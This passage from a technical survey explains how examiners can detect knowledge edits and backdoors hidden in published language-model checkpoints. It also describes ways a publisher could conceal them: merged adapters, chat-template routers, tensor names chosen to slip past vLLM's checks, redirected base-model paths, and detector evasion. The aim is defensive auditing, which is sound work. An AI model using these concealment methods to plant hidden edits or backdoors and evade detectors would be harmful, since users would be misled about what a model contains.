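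LadderEdit picks the rank in two steps. It calculates a score for each candidate rank,

S(r) = T(r) / (μ + ε)

where T(r) is the share of the update that the compression would discard, μ is the margin by which the full update passes its weakest test (or zero if it fails), and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The lowest rank with a score under a set threshold goes on to a test of reliability, generalization and locality. If it fails, LadderEdit tries the next rank up.

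Rank 1 was enough for 81% of 2,000 ZsRE edits and 76% of 2,000 CounterFact edits. For 10,000 edits on LLaMA-3-8B, compression reduced storage from 100.93 to 19.44 gigabytes, or from about 10 megabytes per edit to 1.9, which corresponds to an average rank of about 1.5. After 1,000 ZsRE edits, the compressed adapters scored 0.95 for reliability, 0.91 for generalization and 1.00 for locality, the same as the uncompressed ones.

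The system always used the right adapter in these tests, because the researchers had matched every test prompt to its edit in advance. When a trained retrieval model chose the adapter, the average of the three scores fell from 0.95 to 0.92, and with a general-purpose text encoder it fell to 0.88. LadderEdit has no retrieval model of its own, so a publisher has to add one, along with an index of the edited prompts. An examiner can read that index or test guesses against it, as with the stores of other retrieval editors.

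LadderEdit's adapters are easy to notice in large numbers. LadderEdit keeps some version of every edit, so there are as many adapters as edits. At 10,000 edits, they take up more space than LLaMA-3-8B, which is about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits. A hundred edits would still take up about 0.2 gigabytes. The adapters also differ in rank, which is another clue because a publisher who trains a collection of adapters normally uses the same rank for all of them.

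Yu, Qiu and colleagues warn that compression makes individual edits harder to inspect, because a compressed adapter can pass the same tests as the original without containing the same directions. This matters to someone who has both versions, but someone who has only the compressed adapter may find a rank-1 update easier to study than a full one. Its row shows which input direction triggers the change, and its column shows what the layer then adds to the output.

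There is some evidence that the column can reveal an answer. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina et al., 2026) studied adapters with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that made the model output "HACKED" when the input contained a particular trigger. The researchers took the strongest direction in one matrix update of Llama-3.2-3B and listed the 20 vocabulary tokens it favoured most. When 5% of the training examples contained the backdoor, the first "HACK"-like token appeared at position 4.75 on average, but at 1% the list usually had no such token. An adapter trained on a single fact should resemble the 5% case more than the 1% case, so an examiner could reasonably search a LadderEdit column for "Starmer". The paper did not test this on edited facts.

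### Transformer-Patcher: a wider last layer

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer-Patcher*, correct mistakes by adding neurons to the model's last feed-forward layer. A neuron here is one entry of the expanded vector. It has a key k, which determines how strongly the neuron responds to an input, and a value v, which the neuron adds to the layer's output. For an input q, the layer with one extra neuron outputs

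FFN(q) + a·v, where a = Act(q·k + b)

FFN(q) is the original layer's output, b is a trained number, and Act is the model's usual activation function, which turns negative inputs into zero or close to zero. The neuron therefore has little or no effect on the output unless q·k + b is positive. The activation function acts as the router, so Transformer-Patcher needs no separate code to decide when an edit applies.

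The key starts out parallel to the activation that led to the mistake, scaled so that q·k equals 1. Training then makes the right token more probable, keeps the neuron active on the mistake, and keeps it inactive on up to 40,000 stored activations from other examples. After a sequence of about 140 edits, a BART model that answered ZsRE questions kept 99.6% of its original accuracy on unseen questions when training used the stored activations, but only 15% when it didn't. With the stored activations, the edits also worked on 82% of paraphrases.

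Transformer-Patcher adds one neuron for every wrong token, so a long answer can need several. In the longest BART experiment, 2,308 edits made the model 4.5% larger. BART has 139 million parameters, and each neuron adds 768 numbers for the key, 768 for the value and one for the bias b, so the edits added about 4,070 neurons, or 1.8 per edit. All of them are in one layer, whose inner size more than doubled, from 3,072 to about 7,100.

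Each feed-forward layer in LLaMA-2-7B has two expanding matrices and one output matrix, so adding n neurons adds n rows to each expanding matrix and n columns to the output matrix. Adding 1,000 neurons would add 12.3 million parameters, or 25 megabytes at 16 bits. The file header would list the output matrix as 4,096 × 12,008 in the last block and 4,096 × 11,008 in the other 31. LLaMA's configuration has only one field for the inner size, which would still be 11,008. The method's b values would also need an extra tensor, because these layers normally have none.

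A program that subtracts tensors of the same name will fail on the widened matrices because their shapes no longer match. The examiner can cut these matrices back to their first 11,008 rows or columns, which should be identical to the base. If they aren't, the publisher may have shuffled the neurons, which doesn't affect the output as long as all three matrices use the same order. The examiner should therefore match neurons by their weights before concluding that the base weights have changed.

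A publisher could also make the width uniform by widening every layer to 12,008, filling the added width with zeros in the other 31 blocks, and changing the configuration to match. This would add about 0.76 gigabytes. Without the b values, a standard LLaMA class could run the model. A comparison with LLaMA-2-7B would still reveal the changed configuration and the rows of zeros.

The extra neurons should be easier to read than a GRACE value or a WISE copy, because no later block changes what they add to the output. An examiner can multiply a neuron's value by the matrix that turns the model's final vector into token scores to see which tokens the neuron promotes. For the prime minister edit, "Keir" should rank near the top and "Boris" near the bottom, since training raises the right token's score and lowers the wrong one's. If the neurons are still in their original order, consecutive ones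 may promote the successive tokens of a longer answer.

Prompting the model can also reveal the added neurons, even if the prompt is unrelated to the edit. GRACE and WISE give exactly the base model's output when their routers do not fire, but an inactive neuron with the activation function GELU outputs a value close to zero rather than exactly zero. Huang and colleagues aim to keep q·k + b at −3 or lower on unrelated inputs, where the magnitude of GELU's output is at most about 0.004. Thousands of such neurons could shift the token probabilities slightly on every prompt. LLaMA uses SiLU, whose output at −3 has a magnitude of about 0.14, so an editor for LLaMA would need a stricter limit. With ReLU, another common activation function, inactive neurons output exactly zero, so this test would not reveal them.

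### Merging an adapter into the base weights

A publisher can hide an ordinary LoRA adapter by adding its product to the matrix and saving the result under the old name:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

The merged model runs at the same speed as the base. An architecture diff shows no changes, but a weight diff does, as with a WISE copy saved in place of the original.

A rank-8 adapter can change all 45.1 million entries of W, but the difference W′ − W is still the sum of eight products of a column and a row. Its singular value decomposition has eight large values, followed by a sharp drop. The difference from a full fine-tune normally has no such drop, and ROME's has only one large value. The examiner can rebuild a working adapter from the eight columns and rows, but cannot recover the original B and A, because many pairs give the same product.

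Rounding makes this pattern less clear. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the possible values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. If an edit changes a weight of 0.02 by less than half that gap, the stored weight stays the same. Larger changes are rounded to the nearest available value. The remaining singular values are then small but not zero, and a very weak adapter may be hard to distinguish from rounding. An examiner can be more confident if several matrices have the same number of large singular values, because people usually train an adapter with the same rank throughout.

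Merging works for an ordinary adapter because it is always on. MELO switches its blocks on and off, which a single matrix can't do. Suppose x₁ is the prime minister question and uses block 1, x₂ uses block 2, and x₃ is about baking and uses neither. The table compares MELO's outputs with those of a matrix with both blocks merged in.

| Input | MELO with its router | Both blocks merged |
|---|---|---|
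| x₁ | Wx₁ + B₁A₁x₁ | Wx₁ + B₁A₁x₁ + B₂A₂x₁ |
| x₂ | Wx₂ + B₂A₂x₂ | Wx₂ + B₁A₁x₂ + B₂A₂x₂ |
| x₃ | Wx₃ | Wx₃ + B₁A₁x₃ + B₂A₂x₃ |

The columns agree only if each block has no effect on inputs that don't select it. MELO's training doesn't ensure this, because MELO relies on the router to keep the blocks apart. Loading the whole MELO adapter as an ordinary one causes the same problem, since BA is the sum of all the blocks' products.

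A publisher with only one LadderEdit edit could probably merge it safely, because LadderEdit tests each adapter on unrelated prompts while the adapter is on. With thousands of edits, even small side effects would add up. The papers do not test such a merge. The closest case is a single LoRA adapter that Yu, Chen and colleagues trained on the whole stream of ZsRE edits without a router. It scored 0.26 on the edited questions, against 0.98 for MELO. This is only a rough guide to what merging would do, because part of the drop came from later training overwriting earlier edits.

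### Judging an adapter by its weights alone

Researchers have built detectors that read an adapter's weights without running the model, mainly to find backdoors. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) multiplies out the updates to the query and value matrices, two of the four main matrices in each attention layer, and stacks the results, which for LLaMA-2-7B are 64 matrices of 4,096 × 4,096. A neural network then classifies the stack as clean or backdoored. The researchers built a collection of 13,300 adapters for training and testing. On LoRA adapters for LLaMA-2-7B, the detector's accuracy was 98% to 100%, and it reached 97% with 100 training examples.

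The detector did much worse on adapters unlike those in its training data. When trained on LoRA adapters, it scored at least 99% on three close variants but 50% on AdaLoRA, which adjusts the rank during training. Its AUC on AdaLoRA was 0.000. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random backdoored adapter higher than a random clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. Here, the detector ranked every clean adapter as more suspicious than every backdoored one. The weights still contained a usable signal, but an investigator would need labelled AdaLoRA examples to know to reverse the ranking.

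Detectors also did poorly on unfamiliar backdoors. Sun and colleagues trained each detector on one kind of attack and tested it on the other three. In 11 of the 12 combinations, accuracy was between 50% and 64%. Training on three kinds at once, using a different loss and averaging several detectors, raised accuracy on the fourth to between 90% and 95%. The detector also needs retraining for every new matrix size, so each base model with different dimensions requires its own collection of adapters.

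An attacker can also adjust an adapter's weights to get past the detector. In one test, attackers who had trained their own copy of the detector evaded the original 65% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary inputs did not change, and the backdoor still worked in 79% of cases. Sun and colleagues consider this a significant drawback for the attacker, but many attackers would probably accept it.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues replace the large network with a logistic regression on 20 numbers. These are five statistics for the update to each of the four attention matrices in one layer: the largest singular value, the overall size, the largest singular value's share of the total, the entropy of the singular values (how evenly the total is spread among them), and how heavy-tailed the entries are. They trained the regression on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, and it made no mistakes on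 100 new adapters for each of three model families. However, each family needed its own detector, and the test used the same two triggers as the training data, so the result is weak evidence about other attacks.

Lelle's experiments show how much such results can depend on the base model. He trained adapters to recognize malicious prompts and added a backdoor that made them approve any prompt beginning with a certain technical citation. For each adapter, he measured the size of the update to every matrix and calculated the average and the spread. The AUCs were:

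| Base model | Spread of sizes | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | At most 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.56 | 1.000 |

In the 7B model, the random starting point of training affected the sizes more than the backdoor did. The perfect score on Llama comes from only six adapters, with several statistics to choose from, so it may be due to luck. In the 1.5B model, the spread separated backdoored adapters from clean ones at every rank tested, but the right threshold depended on the rank. The threshold for rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32.

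None of these three papers tests its detector on a knowledge edit, and there are reasons to doubt that the detectors would work on the editors described here. The detectors from Sun and colleagues and from Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues examine only attention matrices. MELO's published settings put its adapters on feed-forward matrices, and Transformer-Patcher has no adapter, so these detectors would have nothing to examine in either. Lelle did include feed-forward matrices and found that the backdoor depended most on the output matrix in the middle and later blocks, where GRACE and WISE also make their edits in LLaMA-2-7B.

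LadderEdit's compression would make the 20-number detector unreliable even if the adapters were on attention matrices. A rank-1 update has only one nonzero singular value, so that value's share of the total is always 1 and the entropy is always 0. Both values are extreme for the detector and identical for every rank-1 adapter, whatever it contains, so the detector might flag all of LadderEdit's compressed edits simply because they are compressed.

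An examiner could train a new detector on knowledge edits, since editors can produce many labelled examples. The detector might learn to tell edited adapters from ordinary ones. Telling false edits from true ones would be much harder, because an editor trains "Boris Johnson" into an adapter the same way it trains in "Keir Starmer".

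## What happens when an edited model is published and loaded with standard tools

A knowledge editor changes a model in memory. For the edits to reach anyone else, the publisher has to save the model to files, and the user's software has to rebuild it from those files. That software is usually Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running published models. The company's *Transformers v5* (2025) reports more than 3 million installations of the library a day and more than 750,000 compatible checkpoints on the Hub.

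Suppose a publisher has used EasyEdit to make 1,000 GRACE edits to LLaMA-2-7B, including the one about the British prime minister, and wants to share the result on the Hub.

### Saving the edited model

Saving a GRACE-edited model with `save_pretrained` may fail because EasyEdit's GRACE adapter registers the edited matrix under two names, `weight` and `layer.weight`. Microsoft's Phi 3.5 Vision also has two names for one tensor, and `save_pretrained` stopped with an error because the sharing did not match the model's configuration (*RuntimeError When Saving Phi 3.5 Vision Due to Shared Tensors*). LLaMA's configuration has no entry for GRACE's second name either, so exporting an edited LLaMA model would probably fail in the same way.

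The publisher could then call the safetensors library directly. Safetensors does not store one tensor under two names. According to Hugging Face's *Torch shared tensors*, this is partly because some other frameworks, such as TensorFlow, don't support sharing, and partly because a program that reads tensors from the file one at a time could not restore the sharing. The library's `save_model` function looks for names that share a tensor, keeps the first name that covers all the data, and drops the others.

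The documentation does not define "first", and for GRACE the order matters. In state dict order, the first name is `weight`, so the base matrix keeps its original name. In alphabetical order, the first name is `layer.weight`, so the file has no tensor under the original name and a standard LLaMA class would not find the matrix.

According to Hugging Face's reference page, `save_model` adds metadata to the file for each tensor it drops. An examiner who reads this metadata in the header may therefore learn that two names shared one matrix in block 27, which they don't in an unedited LLaMA-2-7B. PyTorch's pickle format keeps both names and stores the numbers only once.

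Saving also makes the hash check less useful. Transformers now splits a checkpoint into several files only if it is larger than 50 gigabytes, according to Hugging Face's *Loading models*. LLaMA-2-7B takes up 13.5 gigabytes, and the copy on the Hub has two shards. Someone who loads the unedited model and saves it again gets a single file whose hash matches neither shard, so many unedited copies are likely to show this mismatch.

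If the checkpoint has several shards, its index includes the total size of the tensors in bytes. An extra copy of the output matrix adds 90,177,536 bytes at 16 bits per number. Comparing the total with the base model's takes seconds, but the index is a text file that the publisher can edit, so a matching total is only weak evidence that nothing was added.

### What Transformers does with an extra tensor

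A user loads the published model with `from_pretrained`, which reads `config.json`, builds the model class specified there, and fills its parameters from the weight files. The standard LLaMA class has no parameter for GRACE's `values` tensor.

The thread *AutoModel with ClinicalBERT gives UNEXPECTED warning* shows what happens to such a tensor in Transformers 5.3.0. A user loaded a medical language model and got a "load report" that marked eight tensors as UNEXPECTED. These tensors belonged to parts of the model used only in its original training, and the class the user had chosen lacks those parts. Transformers skipped them, and the user's script still produced sensible output.

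The GRACE edits would disappear in the same way. The stranger would see a warning about `values`, and the model would then complete the prime minister prompt with Boris Johnson, as it did before the edit. The source code that Hugging Face (2025) wrote for the load report distinguishes three main problems:

| Label | Problem | What Transformers does | Edited LLaMA-2-7B that would cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
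| UNEXPECTED | The file has a tensor that the class lacks | Warns and skips the tensor | GRACE's `values` or a WISE copy |
| MISSING | The class needs a tensor that the file lacks | Warns and fills it with new starting values | A GRACE export that kept only `layer.weight` |
| MISMATCH | The name matches but the shape differs | Stops with an error by default | Transformer-Patcher's wider last layer |

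In the MISSING case, the model would run with random numbers in one of its 32 output matrices, and its text would probably get noticeably worse. In the MISMATCH case, the user can override the error by setting `ignore_mismatched_sizes`. Transformers then reinitializes the three widened matrices, which erases both the edits and the original last feed-forward layer.

Any publisher who tests the download on a clean machine will notice that the edits are gone. EasyEdit users seem to have had trouble with loading. Ecosyste.ms lists questions titled "How to load SERAC weights" and "unexpected_keys assertion error when running SERAC".

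The load report gives an examiner an architecture diff without extra work, but the diff can be incomplete. A model class can list name patterns for which Transformers gives no warning. For example, Hugging Face's *Do not warn about unexpected decoder weights when loading T5EncoderModel and LongT5EncoderModel* added the pattern "decoder" for two classes that use only half of a T5 model. If similar tensors appear in more than ten blocks, the report prints only the lowest and highest block numbers, so extra tensors in 12 blocks can look like extra tensors in all 32. The report is also a logged warning, so a program that silences warnings will hide it.

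Hugging Face's safetensors library can list every name in the file without building the model, which is safer.

### vLLM and GGUF

Companies often serve models with vLLM, a program designed to answer many users at once. Its standard loader is stricter and stops with an error if it finds a tensor name that matches nothing in the model. The error message lists the unknown name and the valid names. Some model classes have their own loading code, which can fail in a similar way. In the thread *KeyError*, the code for a DeepSeek model crashed on a tensor name missing from its table of parameters.

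A GRACE checkpoint that loads in Transformers with only a warning would therefore probably fail to load in vLLM. This gives an examiner a simple test, but not a conclusive one, because vLLM's loader skips by default any tensor whose name contains one of four strings associated with position data that older tools left in checkpoints. A publisher could get a tensor past the check by including one of these strings, `rotary_emb.inv_freq`, in its name.

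People who run models on their own computers often use llama.cpp, which has its own file format, GGUF. A conversion program reads the original checkpoint and translates each tensor name. In *convert : fix autoawq gemma*, Deng describes a compressed Gemma model that failed to convert because the program could not translate the name `lm_head.weight`. Deng fixed this by making the program skip that name. The program can also stop if the index and the weight files list different tensors, as bharatcoder found with a T5 model in *Thanks, How ?*.

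Both reports concern older versions of the converter. If the converter still works this way, `values` would stop the conversion, and the publisher would have to remove the tensor or modify the converter. Even with a modified converter, the edits would not work, because llama.cpp has its own code for each architecture and would not run GRACE's router. A GGUF file that works in unmodified llama.cpp is therefore very unlikely to contain a working codebook, though it could easily contain a weight edit or a merged adapter, since neither needs extra tensors.

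### What can carry the router

The usual way to supply the router for GRACE or WISE edits is custom model code. The `auto_map` entry in `config.json` links a checkpoint to its Python class, which for GRACE could wrap block 27's output matrix and load the keys. According to Hugging Face's loading guide, users must agree to run such code by setting `trust_remote_code=True`.

A publisher can make agreeing to run custom code optional by setting the model type in the configuration to one that Transformers already supports, such as `llama`. A user who sets `trust_remote_code` then gets the edited model, while anyone else should get the standard class, a warning about extra tensors, and unedited answers. An examiner should therefore load the checkpoint both ways, in an isolated environment, and compare the answers. If the publisher invents a new model type and supplies no code for it, Transformers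 cannot find a matching class and stops with an error, which Hugging Face's *Troubleshoot* covers.

Many legitimate models need custom code, so users routinely agree to run it. Hugging Face recommends loading these models from a specific revision, identified by a commit hash, so that the publisher's later changes to the code don't affect the user. This protects against changes to files in that repository, but not to anything the code downloads from elsewhere when it runs. The `auto_map` entry can also refer to a class in a different repository, so a folder with no Python files can still depend on custom code. The examiner has to download and read that repository too.

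A publisher could also release the edited model as a pickled object, but PyTorch has rejected these by default since version 2.6. To load one, the user would have to turn this protection off by setting `weights_only=False` and would also need a copy of EasyEdit's code. The publisher would have to talk people through these steps, so this method is unlikely to deceive many of them.

Malware scanners are not designed to detect knowledge edits, however the publisher packages them. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, present ModelShield, a system that runs a model and records the operating system calls it makes. They scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three platforms between late March and early May 2026. ModelShield found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. One, downloaded 108 times, opened a connection that gives an attacker control of the user's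 computer. PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face uses, detected 56% of the 41.

ModelShield flags a model only if it does something harmful to the computer, such as sending data to an attacker. GRACE's router measures distances between vectors and replaces one of them. Neither step requires a suspicious request to the operating system, so ModelShield should pass an edited model as clean, which is correct by its own definition.

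The router can also be part of a modified serving program, in which case the downloadable files don't contain it. Standard tools make this easy for adapters. Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* documents "hotswapping", which replaces the weights of one loaded LoRA adapter with those of another while the model stays in memory. An operator could combine this with a retrieval model that chooses a LadderEdit adapter for each question.

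**A chat template can carry an edit without any custom model code.** The template is a short Jinja program that turns a conversation into the text the model receives. A publisher could add a condition that checks the user's message for "prime minister" and, if it finds the phrase, inserts a sentence about Keir Starmer. The condition acts as the router and the inserted sentence as the edit. Transformers doesn't require `trust_remote_code` to run the template, because it runs Jinja in a sandbox that restricts what the program can do. According to Releasebot's *Hugging Face Release Notes* (2026), version 5.22.2 of Transformers, from November 6, 2026, strengthened this sandbox. The sandbox protects the user's computer but doesn't stop the template from adding text to the prompt, which is part of its normal function. An examiner should therefore compare the template with the base model's line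 by line.

### Adapters and the base they load

An ordinary LoRA adapter is much easier to publish, because Transformers loads it automatically. When `from_pretrained` finds an `adapter_config.json`, it loads the model named in the `base_model_name_or_path` field and applies the adapter to it. If the publisher trains the prime minister edit into a LoRA adapter, anyone who has Hugging Face's PEFT library will get the edit by using the standard loading command, without having to agree to anything.

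Code from Hugging Face (2023) loads the adapter's weights from `adapter_model.safetensors` or, if that file is missing, from the pickled `adapter_model.bin`. Either file can contain complete matrices as well as thin ones. PEFT's `modules_to_save` setting is for layers that the user wants to train in full alongside the adapter. A publisher could use it to ship a whole output matrix edited with ROME while leaving the base model's files untouched. The examiner should check the configuration for this setting and subtract the base model's corresponding matrix from any complete matrix in the adapter file.

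The result is harder to predict when a folder contains both full model weights and an adapter configuration, because the field `base_model_name_or_path` may name a different model. In the thread *Proper way of saving/loading models for complex workflows*, a user changed a model's vocabulary and added an adapter, but the saved configuration still named the original model on the Hub. Older versions of Transformers could load the named model even if the folder contained its own. The thread *Issues loading this model in offline mode* describes a local folder with a `config.json` that would not load without an internet connection, because Transformers tried to reach the repository on the Hub.

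Goodhart, in *fix*, a code change from early March 2026, altered this rule for local folders. If the user gives a path on disk and the folder has a `config.json`, Transformers now treats the folder as a full model with an adapter included, and the name in the adapter configuration no longer overrides it. Goodhart's description covers only paths on disk. A Hub repository that the user loads by name doesn't meet that condition, so the old rule probably still applies there:

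| How the user loads a folder with both | Base model that Transformers uses |
|---|---|
| Local folder, before the change | The one named in the adapter configuration |
| Local folder, since the change | The one in the folder |
| Hub repository by name | Probably the one named in the adapter configuration |

If loading a repository by name can give different weights from loading a downloaded copy, a publisher could use this to hide edits. They could upload an exact copy of LLaMA-2-7B with an adapter configuration that names a second repository, which contains edited weights. An examiner who downloaded the first repository would find that every shard passes the hash check, and running the folder locally would use those clean weights. But a user who loaded the first repository by name would get the edited weights.

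To rule this out, the examiner should first read `base_model_name_or_path`, download the model it names, and compare that model with the claimed base too. It also helps to load the repository by name and check which files Transformers downloads. The result can also change on a machine without PEFT, where Transformers would probably ignore the adapter configuration and load the full weights in the folder as an ordinary model.

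### The four steps applied to four kinds of editor

The table below compares each of four published models with its claimed base. Its entries apply when the edits work on the user's machine, GRACE and WISE come with custom code, the publisher has released the whole SERAC package, and the LoRA adapter is separate from the base weights.

| Editor | Step 1: files and hashes | Step 2: tensor names and shapes | Step 3: shared values | Step 4: configuration and code | What the examiner learns |
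|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codebook (GRACE) | Usually a Python file, perhaps a file of keys | `values`, and up to two extra matrices the size of W | No difference | A router that measures distances to keys | The minimum number of edits, and whether a guessed prompt is one of them |
| Side memory (WISE) | Usually a Python file | One extra matrix the size of W | No difference | A router that compares two outputs | Which layer has the edits, and what they changed in it |
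| Wrapper (SERAC) | Extra models, tokenizers and a cache | Nothing new in the base model's shards | No difference | Code that connects the models | The text of every edit |
| Adapter (LoRA) | An adapter configuration and weight file | Pairs of thin matrices | No difference | The rank, the scaling factor and the named base | Which layers the adapter changes, and by how much |

Step 3 finds nothing in any of the four, but it is still worth doing. It rules out a weight edit made alongside the visible component, and the examiner needs to know that W is unchanged before subtracting it from a WISE copy.

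The examiner learns more by combining steps 2 and 4. Extra tensors that no code uses are probably left over from an edit that no longer works, as with a plain state-dict export from GRACE. Code that changes the model's output without extra tensors suggests that the edit is in a text file, in the code itself, or on a server the code contacts. If the tensors and the code match, the examiner can disable the component and see which answers change.

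### When the comparison misleads

A program that compares only the tensors with LLaMA-2-7B's 291 tensor names will report a perfect match for a GRACE checkpoint that kept those names, because it skips `values` and the spare copy of the matrix. The program should therefore first list every tensor in both checkpoints.

The list of tensors has to come from the files because Transformers drops unexpected tensors when it loads a model. Many people would load both models in Transformers and compare their state dicts. They would find the loaded models identical, even though the edited checkpoint contains 1,000 replacement vectors and custom code that the examiner didn't run.

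Extra tensors are also common in models with no hidden edits. MiMo, an open language model, includes extra layers that predict several tokens ahead. vLLM's normal loader for MiMo skips these layers by name, while a separate loader uses them to speed up text generation. The code change *Fix Loading Model with Modified Config File* concerns a RoBERTa-based model whose own code is written for a main checkpoint that includes LoRA adapters. An examiner who treated every unexplained tensor as an edit would wrongly accuse both publishers.

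Conversely, some edits fit a standard architecture. Widening every block makes room for Transformer-Patcher's neurons, and a field in LLaMA's configuration, `mlp_bias`, provides the bias vectors they need. In LLaMA's feed-forward layer, one expanding matrix feeds the activation function, and the layer multiplies the result by the output of the other expanding matrix. For each added neuron, the publisher puts the key k and the bias b in the matrix that feeds the activation function, and gives the other matrix a row of zeros with a bias of 1. The neuron's activation is then

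Act(q·k + b) × 1

This is exactly what Transformer-Patcher needs, so the standard LLaMA class runs the edits without custom code and should not give a warning.

The examiner can expose this by building an empty model from the claimed base's configuration, not the one in the suspect folder, and trying to load the suspect weights into it. LLaMA-2-7B has an inner size of 11,008 and no feed-forward biases, so the wider matrices cause a shape error and the added biases show up as unexpected tensors. PyTorch's `load_state_dict` suits this test because by default it raises an error for any missing or unexpected name.

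Pinning also helps with mixture-of-experts models, where a publisher might try to hide an edit in an additional expert. Mixtral-8x7B has eight experts in each block and a routing matrix with one row for each expert. A ninth expert would need a ninth row, so the routing matrix would no longer fit Mixtral's configuration. If the publisher overwrites one of the eight existing experts instead, all the shapes match, but the weight diff shows the change.

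Edits to memory tables are harder to assess. If the base model comes with a table of stored facts, a publisher can write new entries into it without changing any names or shapes. A weight diff shows which rows changed, but some memories are meant to fill up during use, so they normally differ from the base. The examiner has to read the changed entries or test their effects one by one. Pinning doesn't settle the matter either if the publisher openly describes the model as LLaMA-2-7B with an added memory, because the extra structure has been disclosed and only its contents can be wrong.

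An extra component does not show what the publisher intended. A correction and a falsehood made with the same tool leave the same kinds of tensors and code, and a leftover such as GRACE's spare matrix may be in a download by accident. To judge the edits, the examiner has to recover their content, as far as the editor's design allows, and check it against reliable sources. A publisher's failure to mention the component is relevant evidence, but documentation can also be poor for innocent reasons.

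No published study appears to have tried this comparison on edited models that people have shared. Ali and Case scanned many real uploads, but they looked for attacks on the user's computer, not for changed facts. The number of checkpoints on the Hub that contain a codebook or side memory is therefore unknown, as is how often the four steps would raise a false alarm. Researchers could measure the false-alarm rate fairly easily by comparing the file headers of several thousand LLaMA derivatives with those of the base models they name, and reading the code of every one that has unexplained tensors.

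## Detection experiments on weights, hidden states and outputs

Comparing files requires a copy of the claimed base model and someone to read the code. Researchers have also tried to detect edits directly from a model's weights, its hidden states (the internal vectors it computes as it runs) or its outputs. Most of this work targets editors that overwrite weights. Only one of the five studies discussed here tested a detector on GRACE, and its scores are easy to misread.

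### Inferring an edit from the changed matrix

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces EditScope, a method that uses the edited matrix to infer which answer an editor inserted. It does not require the edited prompt or the original weights.

To train EditScope, the researchers made hundreds of separate ROME edits and saved the changed output matrix and the inserted answer from each. They then put the saved matrices into the model one at a time, giving it the same five meaningless tokens each time. Training adjusted the other weights in the block containing the matrix until the model responded with the inserted answer. Since the tokens never change, any difference between the responses has to come from the matrix.

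Youssef and colleagues trained on 600 matrices and tested on new edits, some about kinds of fact absent from the training set. They also tried to reverse edits by deleting the largest few components of each edited matrix's singular value decomposition, because they expected the edit to be prominent among them.

| Model | Inserted answer identified | Same, for new kinds of fact | Original answer restored |
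|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 99.4% | 99.7% | 94.5% |
| GPT-J | 97.6% | 94.4% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.5% | 91.2% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2% | 87.5% | 62.9% |

The last column uses the best number of deleted components for each model, between 10 and 15. In GPT2-XL, the largest component was almost parallel to ROME's change (a cosine similarity of 0.98), and deleting it alone restored 87% of the original answers. In Llama-3-8B the similarity was only 0.20, and deleting one component restored 5%.

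None of this helps with edits stored in a codebook. In a GRACE model, W is identical to the base model's matrix whether the codebook contains the prime minister edit, a thousand other edits or nothing. EditScope would therefore receive the same input and give the same answer in every case. Deleting components of W would not remove the edit either, because GRACE does not use W's output when its router fires.

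A WISE copy has the right shape for EditScope, but it combines hundreds of edits, while EditScope was trained on matrices with one edit each and outputs a single answer. An examiner would have to retrain EditScope, and subtracting W from the copy would still work better. A rank-1 LadderEdit adapter that a publisher has merged into W is a more promising target, because it changes W in the same form as a ROME edit.

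Both methods are most useful when the original weights are unavailable. An examiner who has the claimed base model can reverse a weight edit completely by restoring the original matrix.

### Scanning a model for backdoors

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, November 2026) describes Neural Sentinel, a scanner that combines several checks to look for backdoors, especially ones that make a model request an action such as starting a program. The study reports results for 22 models, five of them with backdoors. The scanner labelled four of the five as backdoored, and labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models as suspicious.

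The scanner gave no clean model its strongest label, but it did not label any model clean either. It labelled every clean model "suspicious", along with the backdoored model it missed, so that label does not distinguish clean models from backdoored ones here. Tanveer also refined the labelling rule on these models, so the scanner may do worse on new ones.

Four of the scanner's phases gather or examine evidence, and the fifth assigns the label. With a GRACE codebook in place of changed weights, the four would fare differently:

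| Check | Needs a clean reference model | What it could find in a GRACE model |
|---|---|---|
| Compare weights | Yes | Nothing in the shared tensors |
| Try rare and special tokens as triggers | No | An edit whose prompt contains such a token |
| Look for unusual activations | Optional | Nothing, unless a test prompt triggers an edit |
| Search the outputs for requested actions | No | A planted command, but not a false fact |

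The last three checks run the model, so they could still apply to an added module if the scanner loads the module's custom code. But they would probably still miss the prime minister edit, because its prompt consists of ordinary words and its output, "Keir Starmer", is not an action. Tanveer saw a similar result with a ROME-style edit to GPT-2. The change stood out in the weight comparison, but the model was rated only "suspicious", because the inserted output did not request an action.

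One of Tanveer's backdoors changed about 0.0002% of the weights in Phi-2, a 2.8-billion-parameter model. On eight ordinary prompts, the edited model's most probable next token matched the original's at every position, but comparing the weights revealed a changed row 226 standard deviations from the average. An added module can match the base model just as closely on ordinary prompts, but it leaves the base weights unchanged, so an examiner would have no such outlier to find.

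Even when the weights differ, the size of the largest outlier is weak evidence of intent. Tanveer trained one LoRA adapter with a backdoor and another on harmless data. The weight check flagged both, with largest outliers of 14.6 and 14.1 standard deviations respectively.

### GRACE in a study of editing types

Li, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models*, set detectors a harder task than spotting an edit. Given a prompt and an edited model, the detector has to decide whether someone edited the answer and, if so, what kind of edit it was. The dataset has 1,432 prompts, 1,157 edited and 275 unedited:

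| Label | Prompts | What the edit inserts |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural misleading | 307 | Harmful advice |
| Misinformation | 307 | A false claim |
| Fact updating | 221 | An ordinary fact |
| Bias | 178 | A prejudiced statement |
| Offensiveness | 144 | An insult |
| Non-edited | 275 | Nothing |

In one of the offensive edits, the model responds to "What is a rectangle?" by insulting the user.

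Li and colleagues applied all 1,157 edits to each of four models with each of three editors. FT-M fine-tunes one feed-forward output matrix, UnKE changes the weights of one layer, and GRACE adds a codebook. In Llama-3.1-8B, they attached the codebook to the output matrix of the 27th layer, with a default radius of 1.0. They trained the detectors on 70% of the prompts and tested them on the rest.

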